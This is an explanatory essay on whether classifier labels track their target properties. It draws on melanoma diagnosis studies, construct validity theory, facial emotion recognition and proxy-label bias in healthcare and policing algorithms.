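# Whether a classifier's output label tracks the property it names

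## What does it mean for a label to track a property?

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into a fixed set of categories. A spam filter sorts messages, and a program in a skin clinic can sort photographs into "melanoma" and "not melanoma". Most such programs are now built with machine learning. Developers collect past cases already labelled with a category, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match those labels. The developers then run the model on new cases and count how often it gives the recorded answer. People usually trust the program because that count is high. Whether a high count is also a reason to believe that a lesion labelled "melanoma" is a melanoma depends on where the recorded answers came from and what in the photographs the model responds to.

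### A melanoma classifier

Melanoma is a cancer of the skin's pigment cells that can look much like an ordinary mole in its early stages. In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier named All Data Are Ext (ADAE) on suspicious lesions from eight German university hospitals. ADAE combines the outputs of several neural networks. Its training data contained 58,457 lesions from public collections, 5,106 of them labeled "melanoma". At the hospitals, dermatologists took six magnified photographs of each lesion. Doctors then removed the lesion, and at least one pathologist diagnosed it from the tissue. Heinlein and colleagues used one hospital's lesions to set ADAE's cut-off, which left 1,571 for the test. ADAE's output agreed with the pathologist's diagnosis for 1,220 of these,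 or 77.7%.

That percentage compares the pathologist's entry with the category that ADAE assigns. Neither record is the patient's actual condition, *z*, which is whether the lesion is a melanoma. This condition is the target property, which the category is meant to denote. The pathologist's entry is *y*. Such an entry is a training label when a model learns from it and a reference label when a tester scores a model against it. The category that ADAE assigns is the output label, *ŷ* (read "y-hat").

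The distinction between *z* and *y* is an old one in the study of measurement. Hardt and Recht (2021) apply it to machine learning in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, using the example of temperature, a construct, and the thermometer, a device for measuring it. On their account, all data come from a measurement process that involves human choices. A pathologist's diagnosis is therefore also a measurement, which is usually good but can be wrong.

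### Two gaps

The first possible gap is between *z* and *y*. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight outside experts reviewed the tissue slides of 792 suspicious lesions from the same eight hospitals and sorted them into invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, nevus and other diagnoses. The panel's verdict differed from the local pathologist's in 118 cases, or 14.9%. Many of those changes concerned the type of melanoma, which would not matter to a two-way label. Between 56 and 60 cases, or 7% to 8%, changed from melanoma to another diagnosis or the reverse (the published breakdown doesn't show whether four of the changes did). The panel's verdict is not *z* itself either. All eight experts agreed in only 53.5% of cases, and they worked without the special tissue stains that can help with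 a hard diagnosis.

Even when nobody has made a mistake, a label may record something other than what its users want to know. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that medical labels only approximately satisfy the definition of the target, and that developers should allow for this when they report accuracy to the people affected. Data scientists interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) described looking for individual cases that a label definition puts in the wrong category.

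The second gap is between *y* and *ŷ*, where the model fails to reproduce the labels. ADAE missed 51 lesions that pathologists had diagnosed as melanoma and flagged 300 that they had not diagnosed as melanoma.

Ordinary test accuracy measures only this second gap, because its calculation does not include *z*. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) argues that when a working system's labels come from rules of thumb or the habits of human indexers, its score may reflect consistency with the labelling process more than true predictive validity. Keeping the test cases out of the training data does not solve this problem if the same process labelled both sets.

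### What 95% accuracy can hide

Suppose that *ŷ* matches *y* in 95% of cases and that *y* matches *z* in 80%. For a binary label, *ŷ* then matches *z* in between 75% and 85% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 76%, but the rates alone don't determine a single figure.

Take 100 lesions. The recorded label is wrong for 20 of them, and the model departs from the recorded label on 5. With only two categories, a model that departs from a wrong label lands on the right one. If all 5 departures fall among the 80 lesions with correct labels, each adds an error to the 20 already there, and *ŷ* is right for 75. If all 5 fall among the 20 lesions with wrong labels, each cancels an error, and *ŷ* is right for 85. In general, let *c* be the share of cases in which *y* is wrong and *ŷ* also departs from *y*. Then

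share of cases where *ŷ* = *z*: 1 − 0.05 − 0.20 + 2*c*,

with *c* somewhere between 0 and 0.05. If the two kinds of error were statistically independent, *c* would be 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 and the result 77%. (The simple product misses the one case in a hundred where the errors cancel.) With three or more categories a model can depart from a wrong label and land on another wrong one, so the overlap no longer settles the figure by itself.

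A model that reproduced the labels perfectly would match *z* in exactly 80% of cases. Raising test accuracy from 95% to 100% could therefore raise accuracy on *z* by five points or lower it by five, and the test score would be the same in both cases. A classifier that always got *z* right would score 80% on this test and rank below the one at 95%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar effect for people: as the reference answers become less certain, an independent expert's measured performance drops, and at high uncertainty the expert may score no better than someone labelling at random.

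The same arithmetic applies to ADAE if we treat the expert panel as a better stand-in for *z*. The panel disagreed with local pathologists on a little over 7% of two-way labels. If that rate holds for ADAE's test lesions, 77.7% agreement with the local diagnosis is compatible with between about 70% and 85% agreement with the panel.

A real classifier's place in such a range depends on whether it errs on the same cases as its labels. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five types of neural network on a public set of skin images and found that all five misclassified the same images far more often than expected by chance. They then showed six experienced dermatologists 190 of these difficult images, mixed with 80 that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the dataset's labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is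 the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the difficult ones.

So the networks' outputs differ from the labels largely on the images where experts' answers do too, and independence looks like a poor assumption. If the labels on those images are wrong, the true figure is towards the top of the range. But the labels may well be right, since some of the photographs were blurred, and a photograph can lack information that a pathologist would find in the tissue.

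### The usual measures of performance

Accuracy is the share of all cases in which *ŷ* equals the reference label, so it counts missed positives and false positives equally. Sensitivity and specificity measure these errors separately. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the classifier labels positive. ADAE labeled 602 of 653 melanomas positive, or 92.2%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the classifier labels negative, which for ADAE was 618 of 918, or 67.3%.

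Whether ADAE or the dermatologists did better can depend on the measure. The dermatologists, who examined the same patients, had a sensitivity of 73.4% and a specificity of 82.8%. Their accuracy was slightly higher than ADAE's, with 1,239 lesions classified correctly against 1,220. But Heinlein and colleagues mainly used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, and on that measure ADAE scored higher, at 79.8% against 78.1%. Accuracy also depends heavily on the mix of cases. A program that labelled every lesion in this test "not melanoma" would be right 58% of the time but would detect no melanomas.

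ADAE gives each lesion a numerical score and labels it "melanoma" if the score is above the cut-off. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the scores rank cases, without reference to any cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a completely reversed ranking. ADAE's AUROC was 0.916. Calibration measures how well the scores work as probabilities. If they are well calibrated, about 30% of lesions with a score of 0.3 should turn out to be melanomas. Halving every score would ruin that calibration but leave AUROC unchanged.

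All of these measures treat *y* as correct. "Sensitivity to melanoma" is, strictly, sensitivity to a diagnosis of melanoma, and methods of diagnosis vary. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies. All of them used tissue examination for suspected melanomas, but some used clinical follow-up or expert consensus for benign lesions. The pooled specificity of 75.6% for AI therefore averages over studies that established "not melanoma" in different ways.

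### Reliable and wrong

If a thermometer's needle is jammed at 37 °C, it will give the same wrong reading ten times in a row for a patient with a high fever. The thermometer is reliable, meaning that it gives the same result for the same case, but it isn't valid, because the result doesn't reflect the patient's temperature.

This kind of reliability is often easy to achieve in software. A fixed model with no random step returns the same output every time it receives the same image, even if that output is wrong. Poor reliability does indicate a problem, because if eight pathologists split over whether a slide shows a melanoma, some of them are wrong whichever answer is correct.

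Validity also depends on the claim someone wants to make. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adopts the view, common in educational and psychological testing, that evidence supports or fails to support an *interpretation* of a score. ADAE's output could be decent evidence of what a hospital pathologist will write down. It would take more to show that it is equally good evidence of what the expert panel would conclude, and more again to show that it predicts whether the lesion would ever have harmed the patient.

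### Dependence in both directions

A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is also reliable but wrong. Still, its reading rises when the patient's temperature rises, so a nurse who knew about the error could use it. The jammed thermometer is useless because its reading does not depend on temperature.

Tracking is dependence of this sort. The output label should change if the property changed, and stay the same if only irrelevant features changed. For a melanoma classifier, the irrelevant features include the camera angle and the make of phone. Few real classifiers will meet either condition without exception, so tracking is a matter of degree.

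A classifier can meet either condition alone without tracking the property. A program that answers "not melanoma" to every image keeps its answer when the lighting changes, and a program that switches its answer after any change will switch when the property changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns the two conditions into a formal test and applies it to seven language models that judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. On average, the models kept their verdict under 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it under only 31.9% of the edits that should have.

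With skin lesions, it is much easier to check whether the output stays the same when the diagnosis does than whether it changes when the diagnosis changes. A tester can photograph the same mole from different angles. Heinlein and colleagues had dermatologists vary the angle and position, then averaged ADAE's outputs over the six pictures. But a tester can't turn a nevus into a melanoma while holding its size, its site and the patient's age fixed, so the second check has to compare different lesions on different people, which vary in many ways at once.

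A correlation in one dataset therefore does not establish tracking. ADAE's results on lesion size are an example. Of the lesions more than 15 mm across, 73% were melanomas, compared with 12% of those up to 3 mm. Among lesions that were not melanomas, ADAE wrongly flagged 56% of the large ones and 17% of the small ones. Dermatologists also wrongly flagged more of the large ones, at 40% compared with about 8% of the small ones. ADAE may respond partly to size itself, or large benign lesions may share other features with melanomas. The figures fit either explanation because size and melanoma are correlated in these patients.

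In the extreme case, the data cannot show which property a classifier detects. Heinlein and colleagues told their dermatologists to keep skin markings out of the pictures. Suppose they had not, and surgeons had inked a line beside every melanoma and no other lesion. A classifier that responds to the lesion's structure and one that responds to the ink would then give identical outputs on these images, and both would score 100%. Better diagnosis would not distinguish the two classifiers. Even if every *y* equalled *z*, so that neither gap occurred in the dataset, the second classifier would still be detecting ink. To tell them apart, a tester needs a melanoma without a line beside it, or a harmless mole with one.

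## Does the property have to be real and well defined?

Pathologists who disagree about a slide still agree that they are looking for a malignant growth of pigment cells. Many classifiers assign categories whose meaning is less settled, such as "angry" for a face or "high risk" for a defendant, and no tissue sample could show whether either label is right. Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence and anxiety. Since the 1950s they have argued about what makes a test of such things valid, and their main answers differ on whether the property has to exist.

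### A network of predictions

One way to validate a test is to correlate its scores with an outside criterion, such as a psychiatrist's rating. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, objected that the criterion may be no better than the test. Suppose a psychologist uses a psychiatrist's ratings to check whether patients who count the dots in a certain figure are compulsively rigid. One patient does not count the dots but is rated "rigid". The psychiatrist explains that the patient was rather easy-going, but did lean over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good or as poor a sign of rigidity as straightening the blotter.

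Where no criterion is adequate, Cronbach and Meehl define the property, or construct, by its place in a *nomological network*, a set of exact or statistical laws that connect constructs to one another and to what people can observe. A test measures the construct to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts. In an example they imagine, scores on a test of proneness to anxiety correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' tenseness, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. If the test really measured academic ambition, its scores should also correlate with social class and career aims, but they do not.

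The outcome is a degree of validity, which a tester can sometimes put bounds on. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, a correlation of 0.40 between a creativity test and an arithmetic test means that at least 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity suggests that at least 36% does. Creativity would then account for somewhere between 36% and 84% of the variance. (The lower bound is tentative, because the test and the laboratory problem might overlap in something other than creativity.)

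By this standard, the developer of an anger classifier would have to write down what they expect anger to be associated with before testing the program. The classifier's scores should perhaps rise after an insult, agree with what people report feeling, and not change when someone squints at small print. Accuracy on labelled photographs would be one piece of evidence among several.

A measure can also become more trusted than the criterion first used to check it. People first had reason to trust the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch. But different observers got the same reading from it, and samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading every time, so people came to trust it over touch. A classifier that disagrees with its reference labels could in principle come to be trusted over them too, but the evidence would have to come from outside those labels.

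### Interpretations and uses

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a property of how people interpret and use test scores, not of the test itself. He names two main threats to validity. In *construct underrepresentation*, the assessment leaves out part of the construct. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something other than the construct affects the scores, as when hard wording lowers the marks of poor readers who know the subject. Both threats apply to a program that labels anger from faces alone, since it ignores voice and situation and may respond to the lowered brows of a person who is concentrating.

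Messick also counts a test's social consequences as evidence about its validity, which is the most disputed part of his view. But he separates harm caused by a flaw in the measure from harm that follows from an accurate description, and treats the second kind as a problem of social policy.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this approach into a procedure. The tester sets out the claim as an argument that runs from the response to the decision, then checks whether each step is plausible. More ambitious claims need more support, and support for an interpretation does not carry over to a use. For instance, good evidence that a person is angry would not establish that they should be kept away from customers. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe an employer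 whose model accurately predicts how long people stay in a job. The employer takes a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. The forecast's accuracy does not support the inference about diligence or the decision to reject.

This view became the official one in the US testing profession. The joint testing standards, which Shepard (2016) quotes in *Evaluating test validity*, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of scores for proposed uses. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the word now covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether anyone should act on it. The objection seems right for classifiers. A hospital may have good reasons not to act on an accurate label, and calling the label invalid would obscure the fact that the problem is with using it.

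### Existence and cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) give the third account in *The concept of validity*. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, correlations with other attributes are irrelevant to validity, and researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores.

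For a melanoma classifier, the first condition is easy to accept, and a developer can try to trace how malignant growth changes a lesion's appearance and how those changes alter the output. The second condition is weaker than it looks. The imaginary classifier that responds to a line of ink beside every melanoma satisfies a literal reading of the definition. The growth leads the surgeon to draw the line, and the line produces the output, so variation in the disease causes variation in the label. Only a study of the process would show that the causal chain runs through a surgeon who has already made the diagnosis.

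The accounts disagree most clearly about properties that turn out not to exist. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. *The end of construct validity*, a later paper that Borsboom co-wrote, argues that on the dominant view, interpretations of phlogiston measures were valid until the theory fell and invalid afterwards, and calls this absurd. If validity requires the property to exist, no measure of phlogiston was ever valid. A defender of Messick or Kane could reply that a judgement about evidence ought to change when the evidence does. That fairly describes justified belief, but it leaves open whether the instrument ever measured anything.

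Something similar could happen with "angry". Suppose the program's scores rose and fell with insults, raised voices and self-reports, as the network predicted, but psychologists then concluded that no single state produces this pattern. Cronbach and Meehl could keep the label as a summary of the pattern. Borsboom and colleagues would say that the scores measure nothing. Kane would judge the scores by the claim they were used to support, so a video game might still use them to adjust its difficulty, but an employer could not cite them as evidence of temperament. Hood (2009) argues in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* that psychological tests can be valid in the causal sense only if some version of scientific realism is true.

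### How the vocabulary reached machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to computer scientists, who in their view tend to treat a construct and its *operationalization* (the way someone turns it into numbers) as the same thing. Their first example is height. The mean of many ruler readings approaches a person's true height if the errors average out to zero. Averaging doesn't correct heights taken from dating profiles, because men and women both overstate their height, and men do so by more.

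Measurements of apparently simple quantities can fail in the same way. The British benefits system Universal Credit measured monthly income by adding up the wages paid in a rolling one-month period. A claimant who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and would lose benefits. Jacobs and Wallach point out that its developers could have caught this by moving the start date and checking whether the measured income changed.

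They list seven aspects of construct validity, from whether the measurements look plausible to what happens when people use them. Two are directly relevant to classifiers. Agreement with another measure of the same construct (convergent validity) is good evidence only if somebody has validated the other measure, since two risk scores based on arrest records will tend to agree whatever flaws they share. Predictive validity concerns whether the output predicts related things that the developer did not build into it, which is different from accuracy on held-out data.

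Some of the constructs Jacobs and Wallach discuss have conflicting meanings. Their main example is fairness, in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Investigators found that COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, its maker, answered that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. When the groups' actual rates of reoffending differ, a system like COMPAS cannot meet both standards. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagreed about what fairness is, a question of values that better mathematics would not settle.

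Researchers have since applied this vocabulary to tests of language models, where the constructs include reasoning. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 such benchmarks. They found that 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured its target.

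In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) chooses Cronbach and Meehl's account from the three for such benchmarks. The causal account would require proof that a language model has reasoning as an internal attribute, and research into models' inner workings has so far mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Messick and Kane's approach says too little about what reasoning is. A nomological network at least gives the word a definite meaning. Freiesleben borrows one from a theory of human abilities, in which reasoning scores should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

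The drawback is that when a prediction fails, the reason is not obvious. Some studies suggest, for example, that a model can do extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. Either the benchmarks are poor or the human theory does not fit language models, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. He also responds to Borsboom's complaint that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." He argues that a real causal structure would produce correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition.

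That argument is reasonable for a network where nobody knows whether the attribute exists, but it gives a dermatologist no reason to stop asking whether melanoma causes the output. A year earlier, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) took a different line in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They adopted the argument-based approach for benchmarks of prediction, including weather forecasts, where the meaning of the target is less in doubt. The choice of account seems to depend on which part of the claim is least certain.

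### Anger in the face

Programs that read emotions from faces are a difficult case. Many of them assume that anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise each have a characteristic expression. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) checked this assumption against the published research in *Emotional expressions reconsidered*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, they reviewed more than 1,000 findings and concluded that typical studies fail to capture how much people vary in showing and interpreting emotion. The evidence covered adults in Western cities, infants and children, people blind from birth and people in remote cultures. Northeastern University, where Barrett works, reported that the way people convey the six emotions varies considerably across cultures and situations, and even among people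 going through the same event.

The most quoted figure is that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry, which Barrett told The Times in *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019). Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives about 35% for people in urban cultures and attributes it to meta-analyses. The 35% figure also counts faces that make only some of the movements of a scowl, which may explain part of the difference. By either figure, people usually do not scowl when they are angry.

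These percentages are sensitivities. A user of the program needs the reverse figure, the share of scowling people who are angry, which depends on how often people scowl for other reasons. Suppose a camera records 1,000 moments in an office, and people are angry in 100 of them. They scowl in 30 of the angry moments and in 45 of the other 900, mostly from concentration. A program that detects every scowl perfectly and labels it "angry" will produce 75 such labels, and only 30 of them (40%) will be right. Its accuracy is 88.5%, but if the reference labels came from viewers who call every scowl angry, its measured accuracy would be 100%.

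Even people read a face differently depending on context. *Context Reconsidered* shows a close-up of a woman's contorted face, then identifies her as Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister at the 2008 US Open. A sharper image of her face alone would not show that she had won the match.

Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner (2019) drew a different lesson from the evidence. In *Mapping the Passions*, published in the same journal, they argued that a test of six emotions and six standard faces does not test what faces can reveal in general. They proposed a richer scheme with dozens of emotions, blends of expressions, and signals from the voice and body. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the two groups blamed different parts of the network for the failed predictions. Even if Cowen and colleagues are right, their argument does not justify a program that sorts faces into the six standard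 categories.

The causal account is of limited help in this case. In the office example, anger raises the rate of scowling from 5% to 30%, so if anger is a real state, it causes some of the variation in the output. Both of Borsboom's conditions then hold, but most of the "angry" labels are still wrong. A user also needs to know how strong the effect is and what else produces the same output, which the definition alone does not cover.

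The EU has acted on these doubts. As Mukundan and colleagues summarise it, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as images of faces. It has applied since February 2, 2025, and Mukundan and colleagues still describe it as current law in October 2026. Recital 44, in the Act's explanatory preamble, states that expressions vary across cultures and situations and even within one person, and that systems for inferring emotions have limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. It also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education. A more accurate program would address only the scientific objections, and the ban has no exception for accuracy.

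### Bad measures, rival definitions and mixed categories

Under the single complaint that a label is invalid, people run together problems that need different remedies.

Sometimes the property is real and the measure is bad. Monthly income is a definite sum of money, but Universal Credit miscalculated it. Diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, also has a clear definition, and it leaves visible signs in a photograph of the eye. Mukundan and colleagues use it as an example where construct validity is achievable. Graders may still disagree and images may be blurred, but more graders and better cameras help because everyone is trying to measure the same thing.

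In other cases the word has several defensible definitions. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two psychologists who study aggressiveness. One means open assaults on other people and the other includes repressed hostility, so evidence that persuades the second that a test works will persuade the first that it doesn't. Toxicity in online comments and strategic deception in language models have the same problem. Improving the labels will not help until someone has chosen a definition and written it down. A tester can then check the classifier against that definition, but people who reject the definition will need a separate validation.

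The hardest case is a category with no single property behind it under any definition. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychologist who builds an intelligence test from seven parts, among them vocabulary, arithmetic, reaction time and the ability to divide a line in half. Scores on four of the parts rise and fall together, but the other three have almost nothing in common with them or with each other. A classifier could still learn to predict very accurately whether a person's total score is "high", and its predictions could be useful if the total forecast something an employer cared about. But the label "high" would not correspond to any property of the person beyond the total itself. It would be more sensible to split the category, or to drop the name and report the forecast.

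A label can support good predictions even if no single real property lies behind it. But calling the label *correct* requires a definition clear enough that evidence could count against the claim, and a property that fits the definition.

Anger seems to involve all of these problems. People can report feeling it, but their faces are a poor guide to what they report. Researchers also disagree about how to divide up the emotions, and they haven't settled whether all the episodes people call anger share one underlying state. Renaming the output "scowling" would remove most of the difficulty, since anyone can check for a scowl in the photograph, but buyers would then have much less reason to want the program.

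## What if the training label is only a stand-in?

A program that detects scowls and reports anger uses a visible expression in place of an emotion that a camera can't record. Developers often make such substitutions on purpose. For example, a hospital has no record of how much help each patient will need next year, but it has everyone's past bills. A developer can train a model to predict bills and use its output to look for patients in need. The bill is then a proxy label, which the model may predict very well.

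### What training converges to

Suppose a model receives inputs *x*, such as a patient's age and past diagnoses, and predicts a number *f*(*x*). Training with squared error penalises each prediction by (*y* − *f*(*x*))². Among all patients with the same inputs, the average penalty splits into two parts:

average penalty = variance of *y* given *x* + (E[*y*|*x*] − *f*(*x*))²

Here E[*y*|*x*] is the average training label among cases with inputs *x*. The model can't change the variance, and the other part is zero only when *f*(*x*) = E[*y*|*x*]. So with unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent that average converges to it. For a yes-or-no label coded as 1 and 0, the average is the probability that the recorded answer is yes. Log loss, the usual penalty for training classifiers, is minimized by the same prediction.

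The target property *z* appears nowhere in this calculation. If *z* is a number on the same scale as *y*, let *b*(*x*) be the average difference between them among cases with inputs *x*. The trained model then gives

*f*(*x*) = E[*z*|*x*] + *b*(*x*).

Clerical errors that make bills too high as often as too low average out, so they leave *b*(*x*) at zero. If one group of patients receives $1,000 less care than others with the same illnesses, the shortfall remains in the average, and training on more records of the same kind only makes the model reproduce it more exactly.

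A constant *b* would do little harm to a program that only ranks patients, because it leaves their order unchanged. The harm comes when *b* differs between the patients being compared.

### Cost in place of need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found such a difference in a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programs give people with complex health needs extra nursing attention and primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year.

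The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the algorithm scored patients using the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not their race. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores for the program, and it asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending, although the score was supposed to reflect health needs.

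The score was a nearly unbiased prediction of spending, so an auditor who compared it with that training label would have found little wrong. At the median score, later spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it was $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were, on average, sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Their laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also indicated more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

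Both findings follow from a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients. The difference was $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues held the particular illnesses constant. Black patients who cost the same as white patients must therefore be more ill on average. Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because the inputs include past costs, which already reflect the lower spending.

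Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, and to Black patients' relationships with doctors. In one randomised trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was also Black.

To estimate the effect on the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably achieve a smaller increase, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year that the score was meant to predict.

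Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, but they seem to have corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues credit doctors with redressing a small part of the bias, but they report a P value of 0.83 for this difference, so doctors may have corrected none of it.

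### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients in the data held back from training whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

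| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. Compared with the model trained on cost, the model trained on health captured about 40% more of the chronic conditions and about a quarter less of the spending, and its share of Black patients was nearly twice as high. A buyer who compared the models by how well they predict cost would choose the one that captures the least illness. This risk is realistic because the Society of Actuaries used cost prediction as its accuracy measure when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms.

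### The case for predicting cost

The developer's choice to predict costs was reasonable, as Obermeyer and colleagues say. The program is partly meant to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs could benefit most from it. Insurance claims record costs in a standard form for every patient, but health has many dimensions, and no single number measures it precisely. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies also predict costs.

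However, the evidence shows that these programs do not lower costs overall. They mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that lead to very expensive care, while spending on primary care and help at home rises. This favours using avoidable cost or illness as the label.

Neither one is quite the target, because the hospital wants to find the patients who would benefit most from the program. That is a question about the effect of an intervention, and health systems avoid it by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. This assumption may be wrong for some patients, such as those whose disease is too advanced for extra appointments to help.

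A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only conditions that somebody has diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts diabetes from age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index. Its training label was a doctor's diagnosis, which depends partly on how often a person sees a doctor. Black patients tend to see primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related attributes. The model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, but especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If the hospital's records undercount illness in the same way, the real difference at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded 4.8 chronic conditions against 3.8.

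### What happened afterwards

The developer confirmed the result by repeating the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predictions of health and cost, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include similar improvements in a later version of the product.

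In 2019 New York officials told Optum, the company behind the algorithm, to stop using it or produce evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for catching a bad label earlier by comparing candidate labels. It reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to choose between cost and illness as the label.

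The practice has continued. *Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025) examined ten articles from 2023 and 2024 that described tools for using the text of health records in clinical decisions. In some of the designs, the developers had chosen an invalid target variable because it was the one their data contained. The articles then cited other goals to justify continuing.

A different response is to change the inputs. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide by Obermeyer and others quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), advises against relying on this. According to the guide, an algorithm trained to predict a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs, and this fault is "far more common" than predicting the right target inaccurately for some groups.

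But the choice of inputs can make the bias larger or smaller. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returns to the same hospital problem. It trains simple and complex models to predict future costs, then tests whether they identify patients with at least three chronic diseases. It concludes that when only a proxy label is available, leaving out some inputs can improve both accuracy and equity.

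Suppose, for example, that living far from a hospital reduces a person's spending but has no connection with illness. A cost model that uses distance as an input will rank remote patients below equally ill patients who live nearby. Without that input, and with no other input that indicates where people live, it would rank them equally. In the notation above, distance changes *b*(*x*) but carries no information about *z*. A developer needs some knowledge of *z* to recognise such an input, because removing it makes the model's cost predictions less accurate.

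### Arrest in place of offending

Courts and police forces use models that estimate who will commit a crime, but their records show arrests. Leaving aside wrongful arrests, a model trained on arrest records converges to a product:

P(arrest|*x*) = P(offence|*x*) × P(arrest|offence, *x*)

The last factor depends on policing. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people in each of two districts commit an offence within two years. Police patrol the first district heavily and arrest 100 of them, but arrest only 50 in the second. A model that can tell the districts apart will learn a risk of 10% for the first and 5% for the second, although the rate of offending is 20% in both. New arrest records will match its predictions as long as the patrols stay the same. If the police use the scores to move more patrols into the first district, they may arrest 120 people there next time, and a retrained model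 will raise the risk to 12%.

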